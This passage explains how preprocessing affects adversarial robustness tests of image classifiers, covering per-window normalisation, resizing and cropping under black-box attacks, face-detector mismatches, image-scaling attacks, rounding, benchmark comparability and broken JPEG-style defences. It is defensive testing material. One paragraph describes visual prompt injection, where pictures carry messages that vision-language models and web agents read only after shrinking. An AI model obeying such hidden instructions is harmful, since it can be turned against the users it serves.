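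Colour images are often normalised with a separate σ for each colour. If one colour has σ = 0.25 and another has σ = 0.20, a single limit of 0.125 after normalisation allows changes of up to about 8/255 in the first and 6.4/255 in the second.

The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model passed to the attack. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, and ε has the meaning defined in the threat model.

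### Per-window normalisation in the CERN network

No single conversion exists when the preprocessing computes its constants from the input itself, as it does for the CERN network that Fink and colleagues studied. The network receives two channels of readings from beam-loss monitors, which register particles lost from the beam while a crystal rotates. It assigns each window of up to 630 time steps to one of three classes, including channelling, in which the crystal steers particles as intended. The preprocessing normalises each channel separately and pads short windows with zeros at the front.

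Fink and colleagues prove that an ℓ∞ test at this network's input always includes inputs that no signal could produce, however small ε is. If a window's readings vary in each channel, normalisation gives the values in each channel (excluding padding) a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. Changing one of these values by less than ε makes the mean nonzero, so the altered input is within the budget but cannot be the normalised form of any signal.

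The proof shows that impossible inputs exist, but they may not distort a robustness score much. In the example with three readings, the impossible values −1.22, 0.1 and 1.22 each differ by at most 0.04 from the corresponding values −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19, which real readings can produce. A network might well respond similarly to both sets, so experiments are needed to measure the distortion.

For these, the researchers built a wrapper, an extra layer in front of the network that carries out the real preprocessing in a form that gradients can pass through. The attack controls variables u between −1 and 1, and the wrapper turns them into an altered signal:

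> x̂ = x + σ(x) · (ε_com · u_com + ε_ind · u_ind)

Here u_com is a disturbance that both channels share at each time step, and u_ind is a separate disturbance for each channel. Scaling by σ(x), the channel's own standard deviation, keeps the same budget from overwhelming a quiet channel. The wrapper then normalises x̂, applies the padding and passes the result to the network. Because it recomputes the mean and standard deviation from x̂, the gradient includes the effect of one changed reading on every normalised value in the channel.

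In the main test, ε_com was 0.10 and ε_ind was 0.02, so a reading could move by up to 12% of its channel's standard deviation. The researchers chose these values as a cautious upper limit on the noise in normal sensor data. Since every u stays between −1 and 1, an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1 can search this space without modification.

They ran PGD on 296 test windows with two widely used attack libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and recorded the robust accuracy that the library reported for each set-up. They then rebuilt every supposed adversarial example as a signal and ran it through the deployed pipeline. They counted a failure only if the label still changed, the padding was intact and each channel had stayed within its limits.

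| What the attack altered | Library | Reported by the tool | After checking in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, full wrapper | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Signal, full wrapper | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Signal, with mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Signal and padding | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Signal, full preprocessing, one overall limit instead of the noise model | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
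| Network input, one overall limit (the naive attack) | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

The naive attack reported failures on 268 of the 296 windows, but the check confirmed only 69 of them. A developer who relied on the tool's figure would have concluded that the network was nearly useless under attack.

The shortcuts also hid real failures. When ART could alter the padding, it reported 84 failures, of which 24 were real. With the full wrapper, it found 48, all real. Before the check, the shortcut therefore made the network look worse than it was, and after the check it made the network look better than it was, because the search had followed directions that led to impossible inputs. Checking candidates at the end is necessary, but it can't replace an attack that accounts for the preprocessing from the start.

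The naive attack also missed real failures. It left robust accuracy at 0.767, but Foolbox, with the same overall limit and the full preprocessing, brought it down to 0.669 by finding failures on about 29 more windows. Fink and colleagues compare 0.095 with 0.794 and report a gap of about 70 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the threat model, because an overall limit lets the two channels move independently in a way the noise model does not. Comparing 0.095 with 0.669 isolates the effect of preprocessing better and still gives a gap of 57 points.

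Foolbox and ART gave results 4.4 points (13 windows) apart on the same pipeline with identical PGD settings. The lower figure, 0.794, is the one to use, and counting all the windows that failed under either library might lower it further.

These figures count every label that stayed the same under attack, including wrong ones. The network mislabelled 18 of the unaltered windows. If all 18 kept their wrong labels under attack, robust accuracy in the usual sense would be 73.3% instead of 79.4%. The true value lies between the two.

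The researchers then fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples that PGD generated during training:

| Network | Unaltered windows | Half the main budget | Main budget | Twice the main budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

The gain from fine-tuning grows from 4.7 points at the smallest budget to 18.6 at the largest. On unaltered windows the improvement is one window out of 296, so the safer conclusion is that fine-tuning did no harm there. Both training and testing used PGD, and testing with a different attack might have shown a smaller gain. The table also gives an idea of how much the unit error can change a score. The original network scores 87.2% at the smallest budget and 39.2% at the largest, and these budgets differ by a factor of four, as in the example with σ = 0.25.

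In operation, the network classifies overlapping windows one after another, so a single wrong answer may matter little. The researchers therefore computed one disturbance for windows 190 to 205 of a recorded scan, and it changed the label there from channelling to another class. They tried this on only one scan, so the test shows that errors can persist but not how often they would.

Per-window normalisation also makes robustness harder to prove formally, because verification tools need special extensions to handle its variance, square root and division. The study therefore relies on attacks, although RWTH Aachen's *Paper at NFM 2026* gives its venue as the NASA Formal Methods Symposium.

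### Cropping and resizing under black-box attack

A developer knows the preprocessing and can build it into a wrapper. Outsiders usually don't know it, and most published black-box attacks were tested on networks without preprocessing. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured how much preprocessing matters by running attacks that use only the predicted label against ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier. For each of 1,000 images, they recorded the ℓ2 norm of the smallest successful change after 5,000 queries, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

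One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, needed an average change of 3.7 against the network alone. When the system first shrank its images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, the average rose to 28.5. This increase is the basis for the paper's claim that a single preprocessing step makes existing attacks up to seven times less effective. But the 28.5 comes from the attack's default settings. With tuned settings the average was 16.5, so about 4.5 times is a fairer figure. Another of the attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, and the changes it needed stayed larger than those needed by attacks that accounted for the resizing.

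A system that crops a 256 × 256 image to the central 224 × 224 discards 23% of the pixels. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the whole image, their ℓ2 norm is 256/224, or 1.14, times the norm of the part that reaches the network. The measured penalty was 8 to 16%. An attacker who knows about the crop avoids this penalty by submitting images that are already 224 × 224, attacking those, and then putting the original border back.

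Shrinking an image by nearest-neighbour interpolation works in a similar way. When the resizer goes from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, it copies about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. The same reasoning predicts a penalty of 1,024/224, or about 4.6, close to the tuned attack's 4.5.

Other resizing methods blend neighbouring pixels, but each value in the small image is still a weighted sum of values in the original. In matrix form, x_m = M·x_o, where x_o is the original image, x_m the small one and M holds the weights. The attacker first finds an adversarial example x_m′ at the small size. The smallest change to the original that produces it is

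> δ = M⁺(x_m′ − x_m), with M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. Suppose a resizer turns two pixels into one, and the attacker wants to raise the result by 0.1. If the resizer copies the first pixel, M = (1 0), and the formula raises that pixel by 0.1 and leaves the other alone. If the resizer averages the two, M = (½ ½), and the formula raises both by 0.1, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.14. The formula doesn't keep pixels within the valid range, so very dark or very bright ones may need a correction.

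The table gives the average change that tuned HopSkipJump needed when any wrong label counted as success.

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

For cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, the attack regained nearly all the effectiveness it had lost. Bilinear interpolation blends four pixels into one, so the attacker has to alter more of the original image, and some of the remaining difference is a real effect of the preprocessing.

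Sitawarin and colleagues write that this method is always preferable to ignoring the resizer, but their results contain an exception. For bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, it needed an average change of 6.1, while the attack that ignored the resizing needed 5.1. The smallest change to the resized image does not always come from the smallest change to the original. A second method, which searches at the original size, reduced the average to 3.4.

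This second method also handles compression and coarse rounding, which the attacker cannot undo with a matrix. It passes its trial images through the preprocessing before submitting them and uses the differences that remain to estimate a gradient at the network's input. It then uses a differentiable approximation of the preprocessing to convert this into a gradient for the original image. For JPEG compression at quality 60, the average change needed to fool the system fell from 9.2 to 1.5. Without preprocessing, the average was 3.6, so the compression had made the system easier to fool, although it had seemed to make it much harder.

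The recovery was weaker against one neural-network compressor. The average fell only from 25.1 to 15.8, and the experiment cannot show whether the rest is real robustness or a weakness of the attack. The gain was also modest for a chain that resembles ordinary deployments (resize to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits), where the average fell from 122.4 to 97.9 in attacks aimed at one particular wrong label.

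An attacker can often discover the preprocessing by guessing and checking, so a threat model that relies on the attacker not knowing it is weak. The method of Sitawarin and colleagues starts from two images that differ by one level in a single pixel but receive different labels. The attacker then alters both images in ways that the guessed preprocessing would remove completely. The labels cannot change if the guess is right, but at least one probably will if it is wrong, because both images are so close to the boundary between two classes. On models from the public repository Hugging Face, identifying a common resizing step took about 49 queries on average, a crop 52 and a JPEG setting 70. Identifying the resizing step took 632 queries when the attacker had no prior knowledge of the usual sizes.

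These results also matter to developers who run a black-box attack to check for misleading gradients. If the attack is run on full-size images and does badly, the resizer may be the cause. Running the attack at the network's input size as well helps to show whether it is.

### When the preprocessing chooses where to look

Face recognition systems contain a less predictable step, in which a detector finds the face before the system crops and resizes it. A network then turns the result into a list of numbers called an embedding, and two photographs match if their embeddings are similar enough. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same network for attacker and system and varied only the preprocessing. They tested three attacks and seven face detectors on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. An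 attack succeeded if the system no longer recognised the person.

When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The LowKey attack succeeded only 22% of the time when it was computed for the MediaPipe detector's crops and the system used the OpenCV detector instead. But success stayed at 98% or higher when the mismatch was among MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, detectors that crop faces similarly.

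Part of the fall to 22% comes from the match threshold rather than the crop. Each system had its own threshold, set to give the same rate of false matches. Photographs attacked for MediaPipe had an average similarity of 0.67 to the unaltered photograph in both the MTCNN and OpenCV systems, but the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with MTCNN and 22% with OpenCV. Similarity scores therefore show the detector's effect better than success rates do. For LowKey attacks computed with MTCNN, the average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.58 when the system also used MTCNN to 0.56 when it used a detector called Dlib, but 96% of those attacks still succeeded.

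The interpolation method mattered far less. Croft and colleagues tried four methods for shrinking the face, and success rates did not depend on whether the attacker and the system used the same one. One attack failed when computed with nearest-neighbour interpolation, leaving the photographs almost as similar to the originals as before. But it failed even when the system used the same interpolation, so the mismatch can't be the cause. This result is compatible with the large penalties for resizing in the previous experiments, because the attack there ignored resizing, while here it resized the face and differed from the system only in the interpolation formula.

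The main experiment also made the attacks easier because the researchers reused the crop from the unaltered photograph, whereas a real system runs its detector on the altered one. When they did this with MTCNN, the new crop overlapped the old one by about 93% (the shared area divided by the combined area). That small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, although the attacker and the system used the same detector. The crop depends on the input, as the mean and standard deviation do in the CERN pipeline, and an attack that treats it as fixed becomes less effective.

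LowKey's success against the OpenCV system rose from 66% to 90% when each step of the attack averaged over five detectors and four random resizings, starting from MTCNN in both cases. The detectors in this average came from the same software library as those in the test, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that the attacker has never seen. A developer testing a face recognition system knows which detector it uses and should attack through that one, because altered photographs prepared for another system could make a fragile one look safe.

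### Images that change when they shrink

A resizer can be the weak point even if the network is perfectly robust. *Adversarial Preprocessing*, by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, explains how image-scaling attacks exploit the pixels that a resizer keeps. The attacker alters only those pixels, so that a photograph of a cat becomes a picture of a dog when the system shrinks it. The classifier outputs "dog", which is correct for the picture it received. How well the attack can be hidden depends on the share of the original pixels that affects the result. This share is at most (k/β)², where β is the shrinking factor and k is the width of the patch of pixels that the resizer combines into one. For nearest-neighbour interpolation k is 1, so at β = 4 the attacker has to control only one pixel in 16.

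Software libraries use different patch widths even for resizing methods with the same name. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, bilinear resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow used a patch two pixels wide whatever the shrinking factor, while Pillow widened the patch as the factor grew. When the researchers showed attacked images to 36 people, most of the manipulations went unnoticed with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the factor exceeded 5, but participants always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Those versions date from around 2020 and current ones may behave differently, so the tester should run the exact library and version that the product will use.

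Finding this weakness requires both testing the whole pipeline and using a threat model that allows large changes to a small share of the pixels. The attack makes such changes, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Under that budget, a resizer that copies or averages pixels can't pass on a change larger than 8/255 to the network.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Attacks compute fractional pixel values, so saving an altered image as an 8-bit file rounds each value, changing it by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

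The effect of rounding depends on the attack. An ℓ∞ attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 moves values by exactly eight levels, and rounding does not alter those changes. Rounding has more effect on an attack that looks for the smallest possible change, because the attack stops just past the decision boundary and its changes may be smaller than one level. For example, raising every value by 0.4 of a level in an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.61, which rounding removes completely.

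Rounding can also hinder the search. HopSkipJump estimates a direction by trying many slightly different images, and rounding erases some of the differences. With tuned settings, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the average change the attack needed rose from 3.6 without rounding to 5.0 with it, and fell back to 3.9 when the attack accounted for the rounding. With the default settings, the attack that did not account for rounding needed 29.1, so an untuned test could make a system that simply accepts ordinary image files look about eight times as hard to fool as it is.

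If the system loads an 8-bit file and then resizes it, the test has to round pixel values before the resizing. Resizing produces fractional values again, and rounding those would exclude inputs that an attacker can produce. A tester can avoid having to decide where to round by saving every altered image in the format that the system accepts, loading it again and running it through the deployed pipeline. If many failures disappear, the next step is to repeat the attack with rounding built in, because images close to the ones that no longer cause failures may still cause real ones.

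## Comparing models whose preprocessing differs

Two robustness scores are comparable when the attacker could make the same changes to the same original inputs in both tests. Suppose two classifiers accept the same photographs, but one shrinks them to 224 × 224 pixels and the other to 288 × 288. If the attack may change each value of the original photograph by up to 4/255, the attacker can make the same changes in both tests, and preprocessing counts as part of each system being tested. If the attack alters the resized images instead, the attacker can change 65% more values against the second classifier.

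Converting ε easily accounts for differences in how models scale pixel values, as *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) does for classifiers that read images of financial data. Resizing is harder to account for because it changes the number of pixel values.

### RobustBench's rule for ImageNet

The classifiers on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard crop and resize their images in different ways. Croce and colleagues accept this as a design choice, like network architecture. They attack every network at its own input size with ε = 4/255, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each input value separately, however many there are. They concede that this makes the attack's search space "not fully comparable" across models.

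The rule suits someone who wants to download a finished model and use it unchanged. Comparing the robustness of architectures or training methods requires more care, because part of a difference in scores may come from the resolution.

The leaderboard's attacker also alters the resized image rather than the original photograph. A resizer that copies or averages pixels can't increase the maximum change in pixel values, so an attacker who can change the resized image by 4/255 can reproduce the effect of any 4/255 change to the photograph. That attacker can usually do more, especially if the resizer enlarges the picture. An image enlarged from 224 to 288 pixels a side has 248,832 values, but only 150,528 can vary independently if the attacker has to alter the original. The leaderboard score may therefore understate such a pipeline's robustness to changes in the photograph.

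When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to the benchmark, they found that the same model's ordinary accuracy varied by up to 0.16%, or eight of the 5,000 test images, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspected that functions such as resizing differed slightly between versions, and they fixed the versions, though they did not expect the ranking to depend on them. Repeating the attack would not have revealed this variation. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack's results with four random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points.

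An unnecessary preprocessing step affected a ranking in another part of the benchmark. Until May 2022, the tests on ImageNet-C, a set of randomly corrupted photographs, enlarged each image to 256 × 256 pixels and then cropped it to the central 224 × 224. The images were already 224 × 224, so this cut off their edges and magnified the rest by 14%. When Croce and colleagues removed the step, the top two models changed places.

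These were corruption tests with no attacker, so the correction doesn't show that any adversarial ranking was wrong. The top two models may also have scored nearly the same. But the same resize and crop affected them differently, so even identical preprocessing may suit one model better than another.

### How norms change with image size

Going from 224 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the number of values by (256/224)², or 1.31. If an attack changes every value by 4/255, the norms of the change are as follows:

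| Image size | Values | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2,361 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 4/255 | 6.96 | 3,084 |
| 384 × 384 | 442,368 | 4/255 | 10.43 | 6,939 |

If every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 14% larger for a 256×256 image than for a 224×224 one, because it grows in proportion to the image's side length. The ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to the area, so it is 31% larger.

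A fixed ℓ2 budget, spread evenly, allows a smaller change to each color value as images get larger. A budget of 2 allows a change of about 1.3/255 per value at 224 pixels a side and 0.8/255 at 384. A model tested at 384 could appear more robust for this reason alone.

To account for differences in resolution, Singh and colleagues increased the ℓ2 budget in proportion to the image's side length, from 2 at 224 pixels to 3.43 at 384. They point out that this can make the attacker stronger, because an attack doesn't have to spread its changes evenly across the image. A budget of 2 lets an attack change four input values from their minimum to their maximum, while 3.43 lets it change eleven. With the scaled budget, higher resolution improved ℓ2 robustness only marginally.

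ℓ1 budgets raise the same difficulty. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) sets some of its budgets separately for each model, to keep the attack from succeeding almost always or almost never, and compares the results at those budgets only within that model.

A tester who sets the perturbation budget on the original photograph does not have to choose a rule for scaling the budget to each model's input size. The same ℓ2 limit applies to the same file whatever size a pipeline shrinks it to, and the attack has to go through each pipeline's own resizer.

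### One network at several test resolutions

Higher resolution should help the attacker under ℓ∞ with a fixed ε. If a picture is enlarged by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the attacker can copy any change to the small picture into the large one without exceeding ε, and can also change the four pixels in a block differently.

But higher resolution can also raise a network's ordinary accuracy. A common explanation is that training on random crops makes objects look larger than they do in uncropped test images, and a slightly larger test image brings them closer to the size the network learned. To find out which effect is stronger, Singh and colleagues took robust models trained at 224 × 224 and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 without retraining. The only change they made was to interpolate the vision transformers' stored position information, which had to fit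 the new image size.

Every model was most robust at a resolution of 256 or 288. Under full AutoAttack at 4/255, moving from 224 to the best resolution raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The researchers chose each resolution by its score on test images, which may have inflated the gains slightly.

For their largest ConvNeXt model, they also varied the budget:

| Budget | 192 | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
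|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, raising the resolution from 224 to 288 increases ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.1. The attack lowers accuracy slightly more at 288 (20.5 points) than at 224 (19.8 points), but the gain in ordinary accuracy outweighs the difference.

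With larger perturbation budgets, the attacker's advantage at higher resolutions can outweigh the benefit to the model. At 8/255, the attack lowers accuracy by 45.5 points at 224, 47.9 at 288 and 49.3 at 320, and the model is less robust at 288 and 320 than at its training size. At 6/255, it is still more robust at 288 than at its training size, but less robust at 320. A developer who raised the resolution after testing only at 4/255 could make the model weaker against a slightly stronger attacker.

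Resolution can also change which of two similar models looks better. At 224, a ConvNeXt-T scored 48.6% and a ViT-S with a convolutional stem scored 48.1%. At their best resolutions, they scored 49.4% and 49.3%. Comparing the ViT-S at 288 with the ConvNeXt-T at 224 would put the ViT-S ahead by 0.7 points, although it trails when both use the same resolution.

### Networks trained at different resolutions

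Developers often retrain the network when they change its input size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks, using separate networks for the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The pictures came from three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images to be matched to the program that made them. For each network, they looked for the smallest changes with which PGD could fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

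They measured the size of a change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the individual values. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to create an adversarial example for the most robust models fell about sixfold for pictures of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images get larger.

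That conclusion depends partly on the measure. The ℓ2 norm is √(n · MSE), where n is the number of values, and n is 39 times larger at 400 pixels than at 64. Converting the results of the most robust food classifier, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, gives these figures:

| Side of image | MSE | Typical change per value | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
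| 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

As image size increases, the change per value needed to fool the network shrinks while the total change grows, so two testers could rank the same four networks differently. A tester with an ℓ2 budget of 3 would fool the networks on at least 90% of the correctly classified images at 64 and 128 pixels, but on fewer at 256 and 400. A tester who instead allowed a typical change of 3/255 per value would find the larger sizes more fragile.

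In some cases the choice of measure doesn't change the conclusion. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures, the MSE needed fell 132-fold while the number of values rose only 39-fold, so the ℓ2 norm also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters most when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it may in distinguishing one image generator from another.

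These figures cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they leave out any gain in ordinary accuracy. The higher-resolution networks were generally more accurate on unaltered images, and the researchers note that these networks may keep a higher overall accuracy when the changes are very small. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' table, where the higher resolutions score better at small budgets and worse at large ones.

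Another preprocessing step can reverse the effect of image size. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing at half, full and double their original size. Without any defence, the half-size images resisted attack best in all but one case. When JPEG compression or a smoothing filter came before the network, larger images usually did better, probably because the compression destroyed useful detail in the small ones. At ε = 16/255, the small images often did better again. Results for resizing alone therefore don't reliably predict the robustness of a pipeline that also compresses images.

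### Whether CIFAR-10 results carry over to larger images

Most published robustness scores come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that such results do not generalise well to practical vision systems. They also consider AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple program can detect it.

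One detector uses a Fourier transform to separate an image into coarse and fine patterns, and a standard classifier then decides whether an attack has altered the image. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network on every image, but one version of the detector caught all the altered images. The same detector missed 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which look for the smallest change that works. On ImageNet, it missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack at 32 pixels a side and 4% at 64.

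A defender of the benchmark can reply that AutoAttack does not target the detector. If a product includes a detector, a fair test needs an attack designed to fool both the detector and the network. The network in these experiments also had no adversarial training, so the experiments can't show whether the more robust of two CIFAR-10 models would remain more robust on larger images. As for practical relevance, Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

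The reply addresses the detection evidence, but other results support the doubt about low-resolution rankings. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-T for ImageNet at ε = 8/255. It reached 29.6% robust accuracy, compared with 25.0% for XCiT-S, a transformer from earlier work. They then fine-tuned it further on smaller datasets and compared it with the published results for XCiT-S. The ConvNeXt-T was still ahead on 224 × 224 pixel photographs of flowers, by 50.9% to 47.9%, but the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, at 56.0% and 56.1%.

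A comparison on CIFAR-10 alone would not have shown the difference of 4.6 points on ImageNet. Resolution may not be the whole reason, since the datasets also have different image categories and the researchers had to modify the ConvNeXt-T to accept CIFAR-10's small images. But a developer whose product processes large photographs has good reason to test at that size.

### Testing a change of preprocessing

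Adversarial examples saved before a preprocessing change can stop working simply because they were made for a different resizer. Running them through the new version is therefore not enough to show that the model has become more robust.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests 512 × 512 pictures with a hidden message that vision-language models (which take both pictures and text) can read only after the picture is shrunk. On the same 300 pictures, the average success rate was 41 percentage points lower when they were shrunk to 128 pixels a side than when they were shrunk to 64. At 224 and 336 pixels, no model's rate exceeded 10.7%.

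The study concludes that the attack mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically. That is plausible, because milder shrinking leaves less room to hide a message. But the experiment used the same images throughout, so it doesn't show how well new images designed for 224 pixels would have worked.

A team can separate the two effects by testing the old and the new version, each with the saved examples and with a fresh attack. The saved examples must be original-size files in the format the system accepts, and all four tests should use the same photographs and the same budget on the original. Suppose the team tests 1,000 photographs and gets these robust accuracies:

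| | Saved examples | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old preprocessing | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| New preprocessing | 65.5% | 40.5% |

Testing the old version on the saved examples should reproduce the score recorded when the team made them. If it doesn't, something besides the preprocessing has changed, such as a library version or the way the files are stored, and the team has to find the change before going on.

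A fresh attack on the old version gives the baseline for judging the change. If the result had been 30%, it would have shown that the saved examples came from a much weaker attack. A team that compared the new version's fresh result with its old records would then blame the preprocessing for a drop that the stronger attack caused.

The score on the saved examples rose from 42.0% to 65.5% with the new version because many of them relied on the old preprocessing. The rise is not evidence that the new version is more robust. The remaining failures are real, though, so a fall to 35% would have given the team an upper bound for the new version without another attack.

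The new version's accuracy under a fresh attack is 40.5%, and this is the figure to compare with the baseline. The apparent gain of more than 23 points becomes a loss of 0.7 points. If the fresh attack had left a higher accuracy than the saved examples did, it would be failing to find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The likely cause would be the way the attack handles the new preprocessing.

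For the final comparison, a photograph should count as robust for a version only if it survived both tests of that version. Suppose 408 photographs pass for the old version, 403 for the new one, and 378 for both. The versions then disagree on 55 photographs, with 30 passing only for the old version and 25 only for the new. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a gap of about seven would be typical, so a gap of five gives no reason to prefer either version.

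The team should also compare accuracy on unaltered photographs, especially if the new preprocessing removes detail. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that image classifiers are most vulnerable to changes along the same directions they use to tell categories apart. They conclude that suppressing a network's response to those directions must lower its accuracy on unaltered images. A new resizer might therefore raise robust accuracy but make the product worse for people who use it normally.

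If the team retrained the network when it changed the preprocessing, the four results cannot show which change made the difference. Running a fresh attack on the old network with the new preprocessing helps separate the two effects. If that combination scores 33% and the retrained network scores 40.5%, the new preprocessing lowered the old network's score, and retraining recovered most of the loss.

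## When preprocessing is used as a defence

Image-scaling attacks show that preprocessing can be the weak point of a pipeline, but developers also add it as a defence. They hope that compression, blurring or random resizing will destroy an adversarial change before it reaches the network. This approach is attractive because it can work with a network that is already trained. It seemed to work well in early tests, largely because the attacks ignored the preprocessing.

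### Early results with JPEG and other transformations

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started from the fact that most training photographs are JPEG files. An adversarial change probably turns such a photograph into an image that JPEG would not produce, so compressing it again might bring it back to the kind of image the network knows. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the altered images at quality 75:

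| Change to each value | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG recovered 25 of the 35 points lost to the smallest change, but only 8 of the 49 lost to the largest. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped, the researchers took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the image instead. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, so the benefit came from the particular pattern of JPEG's changes. They called JPEG "far from a solution" and wrote that they did not yet understand why it reversed small changes.

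In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, rounding colours to 3 bits, and two more elaborate methods. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them. Image quilting replaces the whole picture with small patches from a database of a million unaltered patches. They reported that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks.

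The gray-box attacker in these experiments had the network's weights but did not know that the inputs were preprocessed. Guo and colleagues recognised that the critical question was whether an attacker could build the transformation into the attack. They therefore argued that a strong defence should be random and have no usable gradient, which favoured total variation minimisation and quilting. They left testing against attacks designed to bypass their defences for future work.

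Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of models using Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations from over 60% to zero, at the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper.

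### How rounding can hide a shorter route to failure

Suppose a classifier labels a single value "dark" if it is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. The input is 0.42, so the correct label is "dark". Without preprocessing, an attacker has to raise the value by 0.08, which PGD with a budget of 0.1 does easily.

Now the developer adds a step that rounds the input to the nearest 0.1, so 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 all become 0.4. A tiny change to the input therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. PGD starting from 0.42 never moves, so the tester records a failed attack at every budget.

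But any input just above 0.45 now rounds up to 0.5, and the classifier labels it "light", so the attacker needs a change of little more than 0.03 instead of 0.08. True robustness has fallen by more than half, although measured robustness has risen. With one input value, a random restart might find the failure by luck. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a random restart is far less likely to find a combination of changes that works.

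Rounding makes some inputs harder to attack. It moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.45, so an input of 0.53 has to fall by 0.08 instead of 0.03 before its label changes. Inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 get the wrong label even without an attack. Rounding removes the gradient for all of these inputs, so a test that depends on the gradient will report robustness.

Preprocessing with a trained network has a further weakness, since an attacker can target that network too. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, under attack, such a defence could output images with more unwanted noise than the adversarial images it received.

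### BPDA: an approximate gradient for the backward pass

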